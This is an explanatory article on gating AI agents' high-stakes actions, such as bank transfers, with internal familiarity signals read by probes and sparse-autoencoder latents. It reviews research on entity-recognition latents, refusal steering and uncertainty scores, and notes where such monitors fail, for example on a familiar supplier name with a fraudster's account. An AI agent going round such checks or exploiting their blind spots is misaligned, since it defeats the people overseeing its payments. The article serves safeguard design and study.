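# Using a Model's Internal Sense of Unfamiliarity to Gate High-Stakes Actions

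## What is an internal sense of unfamiliarity, and how would it gate an action?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and an AI agent is such a model with access to tools such as a mailbox, a database or a bank's payment interface. Some of an agent's actions, such as payments and deletions, can cause losses or be hard to undo. An unfamiliarity gate is a safeguard for these high-stakes actions. While the model runs, a much smaller piece of software reads numbers inside it, checks whether they look like the numbers that familiar material produces, and holds the action back if they don't. The agent then does something safer, such as asking a person.

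"Sense" here means a measurable signal, as when a smoke detector senses smoke. The word doesn't imply that the model has experiences or feels strangeness, or that it could report the signal if asked.

Suppose an office agent can read a company's mail, search its ledger and send bank transfers. An email arrives with an invoice for €8,400 from Tarn Hollow Packaging, a supplier the agent has never seen. A manager has written "please pay this today" above the invoice. The invoice may be genuine, it may be forged, or someone may have replaced the account number on a genuine invoice. A bank transfer is hard to reverse.

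### What there is to read inside a model

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of words, often three or four characters long. It turns each token into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as adding to this list in two ways. An attention block adds information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network adds a transformation of what is already there. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

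The list of numbers at one layer for one token is called an activation, or hidden state. The four Polish models in Brzezinka (2026), *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, have 32 to 60 layers, and each activation contains 1,536 to 4,096 numbers, depending on the model. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at the last token of "Tarn Hollow Packaging" can reflect the whole name.

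A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. To train one, a researcher needs labelled examples, such as a few hundred names the model can describe and a few hundred it can't. The researcher runs the model on each name, records the activation x at a chosen layer and token, and fits weights w and an offset b so that w·x + b is high for one group and low for the other. This doesn't change the model. At run time the probe adds almost no computation, because the model already computes x. An accurate probe shows only that the information is present in a form that a simple formula can extract, and the model may not use it.

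A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels to train. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations out of a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, write this as

x ≈ Σⱼ aⱼ(x) dⱼ + b,

where the dⱼ are the learned directions and aⱼ(x) is the strength of direction j in this activation, which is zero for nearly all j. Each learned direction is an SAE latent. Many have a recognisable meaning, and these researchers went looking for latents that are active on names the model can recall facts about, or on names it can't.

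Steering tests whether such a direction affects the model's behaviour. The researcher replaces x with x + αd while the model runs, where α sets the strength, and observes what the model writes. If adding an "unknown name" direction makes the model decline a question about a famous athlete, then the direction plays some causal role in declining, which a probe cannot show.

A familiarity signal is any quantity read from a model's activations that separates what was in its training data from what was not. A novelty score is similar, but it measures how far the current activation is from those recorded on a reference set of ordinary cases. Whoever runs the agent picks the reference set, so an input can be novel compared with that set but familiar to the model from training.

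### Four things "unfamiliar" can mean

The plainest meaning is that the model does not know the entity. Ferrando and colleagues made this testable by asking models for attributes of players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got every one wrong. They warn that a model with a signal for this may not have any other kind of self-knowledge. The warning matters for the invoice because the model probably doesn't know most small suppliers in this sense. That includes suppliers the company has paid every month for ten years, since the payment history is in the company's ledger rather than the model's weights.

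"Unfamiliar" can also mean that the model's answer is likely to be wrong. This is a different property, since a model can recognise a name and still get the facts about it wrong. For example, an agent can recognise a supplier but copy the wrong account number. Brzezinka concludes that familiarity and factual reliability are distinct and improve at different rates as models grow.

A situation may also be unfamiliar because it combines ordinary parts in a new way. For example, a payment request may involve a known supplier, a known bank and a modest sum, but arrive at midnight in the finance director's name and without the usual approval. A familiarity signal based only on names can't detect this, but a novelty score might.

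The remaining possibility is that nobody could predict the outcome, even with full knowledge. The agent could know everything about Tarn Hollow today and still be unsure whether the packaging will arrive undamaged.

Statisticians have older terms for part of this. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more information can reduce it, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing itself, which more information can't reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin flip and the Swahili word "kichwa". Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as whether the coin will land heads or tails, but a dictionary can resolve only the first uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that the distinction may be irrelevant to an agent that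 must decide at once. It matters when the agent can refuse, wait or look for more information, which are the options a gate is meant to create. Stopping can be worthwhile if the agent uses the time to look up a supplier, but it doesn't help predict a coin flip.

An unknown entity creates epistemic uncertainty, while an outcome that nobody could predict creates aleatoric uncertainty, and either can make an error likely. Some research addresses only epistemic uncertainty. For example, *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes well-curated questions, treats any remaining ambiguity as negligible, and tests whether a model knows enough to answer.

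Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty breaks down for agents that can talk to people. Suppose the manager's email has two invoices attached and says "pay this". Given only the text, no amount of training data would tell the agent which invoice the manager meant, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the agent can remove it by asking. Such ambiguity is common. *Position* cites Min and colleagues (2020), who found that 56% of the test questions in a well-known set of Google queries were ambiguous.

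Kirchhof and colleagues show that definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict in a toy case, where a learner has narrowed an unknown coin down to two possibilities, always heads or always tails. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, it is at its maximum. If it means the number of remaining hypotheses, it is close to zero. A third definition, the closest to a novelty score, is distance from the training data, and under it the uncertainty depends on how much nearby data the learner saw. Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite Mucsányi and colleagues (2024), who found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 for estimates of the two, so the estimates were largely redundant.

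There is some evidence, however, that activations carry at least part of the distinction between missing knowledge and unpredictable text. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, trained small linear probes on one model's activations to predict where a much larger model would be more confident about the next token. The probes did this accurately and also worked on other kinds of text. If the larger model is confident where the smaller one is not, the smaller one was missing knowledge. When both are unsure, the text may be unpredictable, or the larger model may lack the knowledge too, since it is only a stand-in for the truth.

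Kirchhof and colleagues advise starting with the decision and worrying about labels afterwards, which seems right for building a gate. They point to systems that first check whether an input is too far from the training data and then check the classifier's uncertainty. Either check can block the prediction. The four meanings are most useful as a list of things that any single score might fail to measure.

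### Asking the model, sampling it, or reading it

Asking a model whether its answer is correct is a more obvious way to judge its reliability than reading its activations. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested a version of this on models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The model answers a question, then receives its own answer along with the options "True" and "False". The probability it gives to "True" is the score, called P(True). With a few worked examples in the prompt, answers that scored above one half were far more likely to be correct than answers in general.

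The same researchers tried a second score, P(IK), for "I know", which needs no proposed answer. They sampled 30 answers to each question, recorded what share were right, and trained the model with an extra output to predict that share from the question alone. This method is close to a probe, except that the training changed the whole model. They had also tried having the model state a percentage in words, but dropped it after seeing no major gains in early experiments.

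Stated confidence is still the easiest signal to obtain, since it requires only the model's text. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews its problems. Models tend to report high, round numbers, and their reports can shift with what the other party seems to want to hear. In the survey's own experiments, on four models and runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat even a baseline that used only the number of the current step.

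Sampling takes the model's own account out of the picture. Ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The difficulty is that "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ as text and agree in meaning, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute disagreement over meanings. They sample ten answers. A language model then compares the answers and puts two in the same cluster if each logically implies the other. The probability of a cluster, P(C), is the total probability of the answers in it, rescaled so that the clusters sum to one, and the semantic entropy is

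SE = −Σ P(C) ln P(C).

If the token probabilities are unavailable, P(C) can be estimated as the share of samples that landed in the cluster, which works about as well. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes answers correctly with KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly with G12D. If six of ten samples say G12C and four say G12D, the semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. With ten samples, it can range from 0, when all the answers have the same meaning, to ln 10, about 2.3, when they all have different meanings.

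Semantic entropy catches answers that are wrong and arbitrary, but Farquhar and colleagues stress that it misses answers that are wrong and stable. If the invoice is forged, the agent may still propose paying €8,400 to the account printed on it in all ten of ten samples. The semantic entropy would then be zero, even though every proposed payment is a mistake. Actions are also hard to cluster. Lin and colleagues note that different database queries can return the same result, and that identical calls can have different effects if the world has changed between them.

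A model's activations might contain signs of uncertainty that its sampled answers do not. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematics question on which the sampled answers of a half-billion-parameter model agree on a wrong result, while its hidden state lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty. This is a single example from a small model, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

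The stronger argument for reading activations is practical. It takes only one pass through the model and can be done before the first token of an answer, whereas Brzezinka's sampling baseline needed five generations for each question. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) combines the two approaches by training a probe to predict semantic entropy from hidden states, so sampling is needed only in training. However, whoever builds the gate has to run the model or get its activations from the company that does, and many businesses rent their agents through an interface that returns only text. Research on the agent actions a gate would control is also limited. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, observe that most research still concerns single questions and answers, and Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions can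 judge an agent's tool calls.

### The five parts of a gate

A score can't stop an action without a rule for using it. Let s be the score, τ a threshold, A the set of guarded actions, and d the deferral, meaning whatever the agent does instead of acting. The gate is the rule that if the agent proposes an action in A and s is above τ, the agent does d. Defining s also requires choosing when the software reads it.

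For the invoice, the score could be a probe's output on the supplier's name or a novelty score for the whole exchange, and the two would stop different payments. The system could take the score at the last token of the name, when the agent first reads the email, or just before the agent calls the payment tool. An early score leaves more time to change course, while a later one can reflect the amount, the account number and whatever the agent found in the ledger. The score must come before the transfer, and Lin and colleagues make the general point that deferral can save the most before an irreversible commitment.

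The threshold should depend on how bad a wrong action is compared with declining to act. Under Chow's (1970) rule, a wrong decision carries a penalty of 1 and declining to decide carries a penalty of λ, so the best policy is to act only if the probability of being right is at least 1 − λ. If bothering the manager is a twentieth as bad as a wrong payment, the agent should pay only when it is at least 95% likely to be right. A raw probe output is not the probability of being right, so someone has to convert it into one or set τ by testing values on past cases.

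The gate would cover transfers and deletions but not reading mail, which is harmless and constant. To defer, the agent could ask the manager, look the supplier up in a company register, save the payment as a draft or hand the matter to a clerk. The right choice depends on what kind of unfamiliarity triggered the gate, since a lookup helps with an unknown name and a question helps with an ambiguous instruction. Handing over is worthwhile only if the agent's expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus any loss caused by asking, a condition Lin and colleagues take from work on learning to defer. Handing the payment to a clerk who approves everything would delay it without making it safer.

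### Scoring a gate on ten payments

Suppose the office tests a gate on ten past payments and later finds out which were mistakes. The cases and scores below are invented.

| Case | Payment | Unfamiliarity score | Mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | New supplier, forged invoice | 0.92 | yes |
| B | New supplier, genuine invoice | 0.85 | no |
| C | New supplier, goods never ordered | 0.78 | yes |
| D | Foreign supplier, wrong currency | 0.66 | yes |
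| E | New courier firm, genuine invoice | 0.60 | no |
| F | Local printer, genuine invoice | 0.45 | no |
| G | Software subscription | 0.38 | no |
| H | Well-known supplier, fraudster's account number | 0.30 | yes |
| I | Electricity bill | 0.21 | no |
| J | Phone bill | 0.10 | no |

With the threshold at 0.5, the gate stops A to E. The detection rate is the share of mistaken or harmful cases that the gate stops, here three of four, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it stops, here two of six, or 33%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches the fraud in case H and brings detection to 100%, but the gate now also stops four of the six harmless payments. (Four mistakes in ten is far more than a real office would see, and rarer mistakes make false alarms a much bigger share of all stops.)

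AUROC summarises the ranking without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen mistake scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The table's four mistakes and six harmless payments form 24 pairs. Case A outranks all six harmless payments, C and D outrank five each, and H outranks two, so the AUROC is 18/24, or 0.75.

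Real detectors of wrong answers have had similar scores. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues report average scores of 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a simple classifier on the final hidden state. The classifier, which is the most similar of the three to a probe-based gate, scored lowest. It also got worse when its training questions differed from the test questions.

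A fixed threshold can be useless even when the score has a good AUROC. When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) only on trivia and tested it on arithmetic, the AUROC was 0.928. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, was 0.194, where a constant guess of 50% gets 0.25. Training on arithmetic and other tasks as well lowered the Brier score to 0.042. The trivia-trained score had put the arithmetic questions in nearly the right order, but its probabilities were inaccurate. On a story-completion task its probabilities were generally low, so a gate with a threshold of 50% would have stopped questions the model could answer along with those it could not.

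## Do models represent whether they recognise a name?

A gate that holds back payments to unknown suppliers needs a number inside the model that differs between names the model can recall facts about and names it can't. Several models compute such a number, and researchers can read it at the last token of a name. They can also change it to make a model decline questions about a famous athlete or invent a biography for someone who doesn't exist. It is harder to show that the model relies on this number when nobody changes it.

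### The search for a recognition latent

Ferrando and colleagues started from 34,734 names in Wikidata, a public database of facts: 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs. Wikidata lists attributes of each, such as a player's birthplace and teams, a film's director or a song's album. The researchers turned these attributes into sentences for the model to complete and compared its completions with the database, tolerating small differences in spelling. Following the rule described earlier, they labelled a name known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got none, and discarded the rest.

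The labels are still somewhat noisy. A model can guess a city's country from the look of its name, and it can know a lot about a song without recalling its release year. Ferrando and colleagues accept such errors because they only needed two clearly different groups.

Next they ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on the prompts and recorded its activation at the last token of each name, in every layer. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same model split each activation into latents. For each latent j, the researchers calculated fⱼ(known), the share of known names on which it was active at all, and fⱼ(unknown), the same share for unknown names. The separation score is the difference:

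sⱼ(unknown) = fⱼ(unknown) − fⱼ(known).

The score for known-name latents reverses the subtraction. Suppose an unknown-name latent is active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones, so its separation score is 0.75. A gate that stopped every name that activated this latent would detect 80% of the unknown names and raise a false alarm on 5% of the known ones. The separation score is therefore the gate's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate.

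A latent could score well on players because it responds to something about basketball. To find latents that generalise across types of entity, Ferrando and colleagues scored each latent separately on players, films, songs and cities, and ranked it by its lowest score. A latent that scored 0.9 on players, films and songs but 0.1 on cities would therefore rank below one that scored 0.5 on all four. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of tokens in random text, since those respond to much besides names.

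The best latents are in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the scores rise until about layer 9 and then level off, and the most general latents appear in the same region. The larger Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B show a similar pattern. A gate could therefore read the signal well before the model has finished processing the name. The top unknown-name latent in Gemma 2 2B activates on near misses of famous names, including "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a supposed Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", while the top known-name latent activates on the real versions.

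All these labels came from the model's own answers. As a separate check, the researchers recorded how often each latent was active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff.

| Model | Unknown-name latent active | Known-name latent active |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

In all three models, the latents tend to distinguish new songs from familiar ones, but the rates are modest for a safeguard. A gate that stopped a title whenever the unknown-name latent was active would let through 47% of the new songs in Gemma 2 2B and 24% in Llama. Some of these misses may be harmless, because new songs often reuse old titles and ordinary phrases, and Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some titles may overlap with the training data. A stricter gate that stopped every title for which the known-name latent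 was inactive would catch 94% of the new songs in Gemma 2 2B, 78% in Gemma 2 9B and about 87% in Llama, but it would also stop every familiar song that the latent missed.

The latents might instead track how predictable the text is. "Submarine" is much easier to predict after "Yellow" than after "Turquoise", for example. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text by comparing the latents' activity with the probability the model gave each token. The correlations ranged from 0 to 0.067, and the researchers concluded that predictability alone cannot explain the latents' activity.

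That seems fair for the unknown-name latent in Gemma 2 2B, where the correlation was zero. The correlation of 0.067 was for the known-name latent in the same model, and it is less reassuring than it looks. That latent is inactive on 99.4% of tokens, and something so rarely active can't correlate strongly with a quantity that varies on every token. If we treat the latent as simply on or off, a correlation of 0.067 means that tokens were almost 0.9 standard deviations more probable where it was active. So predictability may well account for part of the known-name signal, and popularity and spelling could too.

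### Turning the signal up and down

Gemma 2 comes in a base version, which only continues text, and a chat version, which Google trained further to answer questions and to decline some that it can't answer. Ferrando and colleagues found their latents in the base version and tested them in the chat version. They asked the chat version 100 questions about unknown entities and counted the replies in which it used a stock phrase to say it lacked information. Then they repeated the questions while adding a latent's direction to the activations at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn.

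Adding the unknown-name direction made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question, whatever the type of entity. It also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name direction lowered refusals slightly. In one case, the unmodified model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but with this direction added it made up an answer.

Directions from the base version also worked in the chat version. Google taught the model to decline such questions only in the later training, but the direction that triggers this behaviour was already in the base version. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that the later training connected an existing recognition signal to a new behaviour, rather than creating both.

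The interventions were large, with an added vector about twice as long as the activation itself. They were also imprecise, as shown by the replies to a question about the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player the model doesn't recognise. Without steering, the model answered Berlin. At strengths of 200 to 400, it replied that it had no information. At 500, it described Barnhorst as a professional soccer player, and from 700 upwards the replies began to become garbled, with stray characters and a changed surname.

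The researchers also removed the unknown-name direction altogether. They edited every weight matrix W that writes into the model's activations, so that

W_new = W − W dᵀd,

where d is the direction, as a row vector of length one. The subtraction takes out of each row the part that points along d, and afterwards no component of the model can write anything in that direction. Refusals fell sharply. This result adds something that steering can't supply. Adding a large dose of d shows that d is enough to cause refusals, whereas removing it shows that many of the model's own refusals had depended on it. But the edit also removes anything else the model expresses along d, so the lost refusals needn't all be due to lost recognition.

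Both effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, steering with the known-name direction did not lower refusals.

### How recognition affects the recall of facts

The latents are active at the name, but the model writes its answer several tokens later, so something must connect the two. Ferrando and colleagues looked for this connection with activation patching. They saved an activation from a run on a question about a known player, then substituted it for the corresponding activation in a run on the same question about an unknown player. If the model then preferred the known player's team, the substituted activation had carried the relevant information. A score of 1 means that the substitution fully restored the preference from the known-player run.

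The patching revealed two stages. Early attention heads (the parts of an attention block that each draw information from particular earlier tokens) combine the pieces of a name at its last token. Later heads then copy facts about the entity from there to the end of the question, where the answer begins. In Gemma 2 2B, two of these later heads matter for all four types of entity. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, they promote words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA", and for the song "Boombastic", they promote "reggae" and "Jamaican".

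Both heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction to a known name reduced the heads' attention to it, and adding the known-name direction to an unknown name increased it. So besides triggering an apology, the recognition signal also seems to regulate how much the model retrieves about the name.

Ferrando and colleagues used 100 prompts to compare these shifts in attention with those from ten random latents. The known-name latent raised attention significantly more than the random latent in ten of ten comparisons for Gemma 2 2B, ten for Gemma 2 9B and seven for Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown-name latent lowered attention significantly more in nine of ten comparisons for Gemma 2 2B, one for Gemma 2 9B and ten for Llama 3.1 8B. The top unknown-name latent in Gemma 2 9B clearly failed this test, although the second-ranked one succeeded in nine comparisons.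 The latent that best separates known from unknown names can evidently have little effect on what the model does next.

They also asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, and measured how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No". It favoured "Yes" even for unknown entities. Steering shifted this preference in the expected direction, but only slightly for unknown entities. The model has an internal signal that separates known from unknown entities, but its yes-or-no answer mostly doesn't reflect it, which is a good reason to read the activation instead of asking.

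### "Can't answer" is on by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model the company released in October 2024. They trained a more readable stand-in for the model's feed-forward networks, built from 30 million features, which are learned directions much like SAE latents. For a given prompt, they could then graph which features raised or lowered which others. Because the graph describes the stand-in, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in Claude itself.

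One experiment used the name Michael Batkin, which Claude does not recognise. When Claude was run as a plain text predictor, without the usual chat format, it stated that Batkin played pickleball. In the chat format, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. In the graph for the apology, features for sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed harder towards the apology.

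The chat format was the main trigger for the "can't answer" features. They received input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant, so the model starts with a tendency to decline. Features for unfamiliar names also activated them, and these too seem to be on by default whenever a name appears. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for Jordan activate features for known entities and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model says basketball.

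So this model declines to answer by default, and Batkin's name doesn't turn that default off. Nothing has to detect that the name is new. The stricter gate for the song titles works the same way, stopping anything that doesn't activate the known-name latent.

When Lindsey and colleagues turned up the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Turning them down in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of basketball. But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to push features well beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their results also call for caution because they selected which cases to present, and the method gave them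 satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### When a familiar name switches off the brake

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a mistake the model made without any steering. They asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the Anthropic study and is less famous, the model said it couldn't confidently name a paper.

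Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were also active in the Karpathy prompt, though more weakly. They suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model made a plausible guess. When the researchers suppressed the known-answer features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features recovered and the model eventually declined to answer. It appears that the familiar name prevented a refusal even though the model couldn't recall the answer.

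This is why Lindsey and colleagues hesitate to call the mechanism self-knowledge. The model can tell familiar entities from unfamiliar ones, but the researchers find it unclear whether the circuit reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows, or whether the model is making a plausible guess about what it likely knows based on the entities involved. They conjecture that more advanced models may have more sophisticated circuits for this.

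A signal that depended on the whole question, rather than on the name alone, might catch the Karpathy mistake. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in an early chat version of Gemma with 2 billion parameters. They searched its activations just before the answer began for latents whose strength differed between questions it then answered correctly and questions it got wrong. The best latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73, similar to the detectors of wrong answers in the previous section. The test left out basketball players because the model declined to answer nearly all the questions about them. On ordinary text, the latent was active where information was missing, as in news reports that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. Its separation is much weaker than the near-exclusive activity of the best entity latents, but a signal that predicts wrong answers is closer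 to what a payment gate needs.

### A null result in a larger model

All of these models are small or fairly old. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (2026), Vicentino repeated the search for recognition latents in Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length before answering. The signal was again strongest in the middle of the model. The best single latent, at layer 31, separated known from unknown entities across types with an AUROC of 0.814.

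Vicentino also trained an ordinary linear probe on the next layer, which scored 0.887. An even simpler method scored 0.859, using the average activation for known entities minus the average for unknown ones as the direction. The 95% intervals for the latent (0.731 to 0.898) and the probe (0.823 to 0.941) overlap, and Vicentino treats the two as statistically indistinguishable. The sparse autoencoder provides a latent that people can interpret, but someone building a gate could use the probe instead, which takes less compute to train and is at least as accurate here.

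The next test was whether steering with the single latent could make the model decline more questions about unknown entities without declining more about known ones. The steering had no effect on this selectivity.

One possible reason is that the latent best suited to reading a property may be the wrong one for changing it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes latents in Gemma 2 models that describe the input from latents that push the output towards certain words. Latents with a strong effect on the output worked much better for steering than latents that matched the input, even when the latter looked relevant to the concept.

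*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect such mismatches. Ordinary prompts move a model's activations in only some directions. An intervention can push them in a direction that none of the prompts did. Two models that behave identically on every prompt could respond to that push in opposite ways, yet any score computed from the prompts alone would be the same for both.

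Guo and colleagues give the example of Gemma 2 9B completing the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Switching off the latent that their discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability. Switching off the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this altered the activations only a quarter as much. The researchers could predict such effects by calculating how sensitive the output is to a small change in the activation. Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, this method got the direction right in 91–97% of cases where there was an effect, compared with 17–35% for predictions from a linear probe.

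Vicentino's null result is therefore weak evidence that recognition doesn't affect Qwen's behaviour. The latent that best separates the names may just be a poor one to steer.

Vicentino then tried a broader change, switching off the top 200 latents, about 0.3% of the autoencoder's dictionary. This made the model confabulate, or produce fluent false answers, without making it any better at deciding when to decline. Vicentino had another model, Claude, check the answers, and on known entities the share of wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77%, while the share of correct ones had fallen from 8% to zero. The effect of the change was 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than that of switching off random sets of 200, so it would have counted as a success by the usual statistical standard if the answers had not been checked.

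The starting figures are odd. A model that correctly answers only 8% of questions about "known" entities either knows little about them or was asked very hard questions, and in either case there was little correct behaviour to damage. Still, an experiment that counts only refusals can't distinguish a model that has become better at judging what it knows from one that has just become more or less willing to answer.

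### Refusal at different doses

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured how refusals change as the push grows. The experiment used Google's Gemma-4-12B, the only one of the study's twelve models that declined questions without being prompted to. The model had to say in one Polish sentence who each of 126 athletes was. Of these athletes, 42 were well known in Poland, 42 were real but obscure, and 42 were invented.

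To get a familiarity direction, Brzezinka took the average activation for the well-known athletes at layer 30, subtracted the average for the other two groups, and scaled the result to length one. At every token, including those of the answer as the model wrote it, the experiment then changed the activation x to

x + α · rms(x) · d.

Here rms(x) is the typical size of the numbers in the activation, calculated as the length of x divided by √3840. Scaling by rms(x) keeps doses comparable across layers. The added vector is about 39% as long as the activation at α = −24 and about 13% as long at α = 8. These vectors are much smaller than the ones Ferrando and colleagues added, although Brzezinka applied them at every token.

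| Athletes | Refusals without steering | Pushed towards familiar (α = 8) | Pushed towards unfamiliar (α = −24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure but real | 81% | 0% | not reported |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | not reported |

Between the extremes, refusals rose or fell steadily with the dose. This steady change is more convincing evidence than a single before-and-after comparison, because an accidental disruption of the model would be unlikely to produce it. Pushed towards "familiar", the model wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist. The share of coherent answers about unfamiliar athletes rose from 27% to 100%. Repeating the two extremes with five random samples per question gave almost the same rates.

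As a control, Brzezinka added random directions of the same length, which never produced a refusal in Polish. At the doses where the familiarity direction had its full effect, every reply under a random direction was empty, repetitive, in another language or nonsense. None of the replies under the familiarity direction had these faults. So the size of the push can't explain the refusals. But Brzezinka acknowledges that random directions are a crude comparison, since a model that produces only nonsense can't produce a coherent refusal. A stricter control would be another meaningful direction, such as one that separates athletes from musicians, at a dose that leaves the text intact.

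The study makes one such comparison, using a direction at layer 44 that separates declined from answered questions. This refusal direction is almost unrelated to the familiarity direction, so familiarity isn't just a measure of refusal. Pushing against the refusal direction cut refusals about unfamiliar athletes from 73% to 36%. Pushing along it raised refusals by only 5 to 7 percentage points and had no effect on well-known athletes.

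Before steering anything, Brzezinka checked whether the familiarity score predicted which individual questions the model would decline. It did so very well among well-known athletes, with an AUROC of 0.955, but hardly better than chance among obscure and invented ones, at about 0.6. Steering along the direction nevertheless eliminated all refusals in those last two groups, so it does influence refusals there. Vicentino found the opposite pattern in a latent that predicts well but steers badly. Predictive accuracy is therefore not a safe guide to the effect of steering, or vice versa.

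The experiment covers only one model, one kind of entity and 42 names per group, and Brzezinka built the direction from the same athletes used to test it. Directions built from some of the athletes separated the rest about as well as the full direction did, with an AUROC of 0.800 against 0.802, but this check involved only reading activations, not steering with the new directions. The full direction also contrasts famous people with a combined group of obscure and invented ones, so it may reflect popularity or the form of the name as well as familiarity.

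### What steering leaves open

Steering experiments show that a direction can change a model's behaviour, but the model may ordinarily make its decisions without using that direction. Similarly, knowing that an injection of adrenaline raises the heart rate doesn't show that adrenaline caused a particular person's racing heart this morning.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal to illustrate which claims each kind of evidence can support. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable from that layer. The layer may not compute it, though, because an earlier process could affect both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes the refusals, the intervention works under the conditions tested, but this doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism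 or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt. To claim that the model would have declined a particular question if its activation had been different, a researcher needs to test the change on that question, and the result doesn't extend to other inputs without a further model of how the parts interact.

By this standard, the Gemma-4 experiment shows that familiarity steering works in one model on questions about athletes. Brzezinka agrees, and describes two ways to show that the model's own familiarity computation affects its decision to decline. One is to change the activation only at the end of the question, where the signal naturally occurs, and only for athletes who weren't used to build the direction. The other is to show that swapping a known name for an unknown one changes refusals because it changes the signal. Researchers could test this by holding the signal fixed during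 the swap and checking whether the effect disappears.

Some of the earlier experiments more directly test the route that ordinarily leads to refusal. When Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-name direction from the weights of Gemma 2 2B, the model no longer made refusals that it normally would have. Lindsey and colleagues traced the route for particular prompts and then confirmed parts of it in the model itself, including for the unprompted mistake about Karpathy. These results make it likely that recognition contributes to ordinary refusals in at least two models. It is unknown how large that contribution is, or whether it is similar in current models many times their size.

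A gate only reads the model's internal state, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.887 works equally well whether or not Qwen uses the same information. But a gate would add less if a model's decision to go ahead already depends on whether a name is familiar, because a gate that reads the same features will tend to fail on the same cases. Such a gate would have let the Karpathy answer through, because it would have relied on the features that misled the model. It would probably also let through an invoice with a famous supplier's name and a fraudster's account number.

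## Does the signal track knowledge, popularity or truth?

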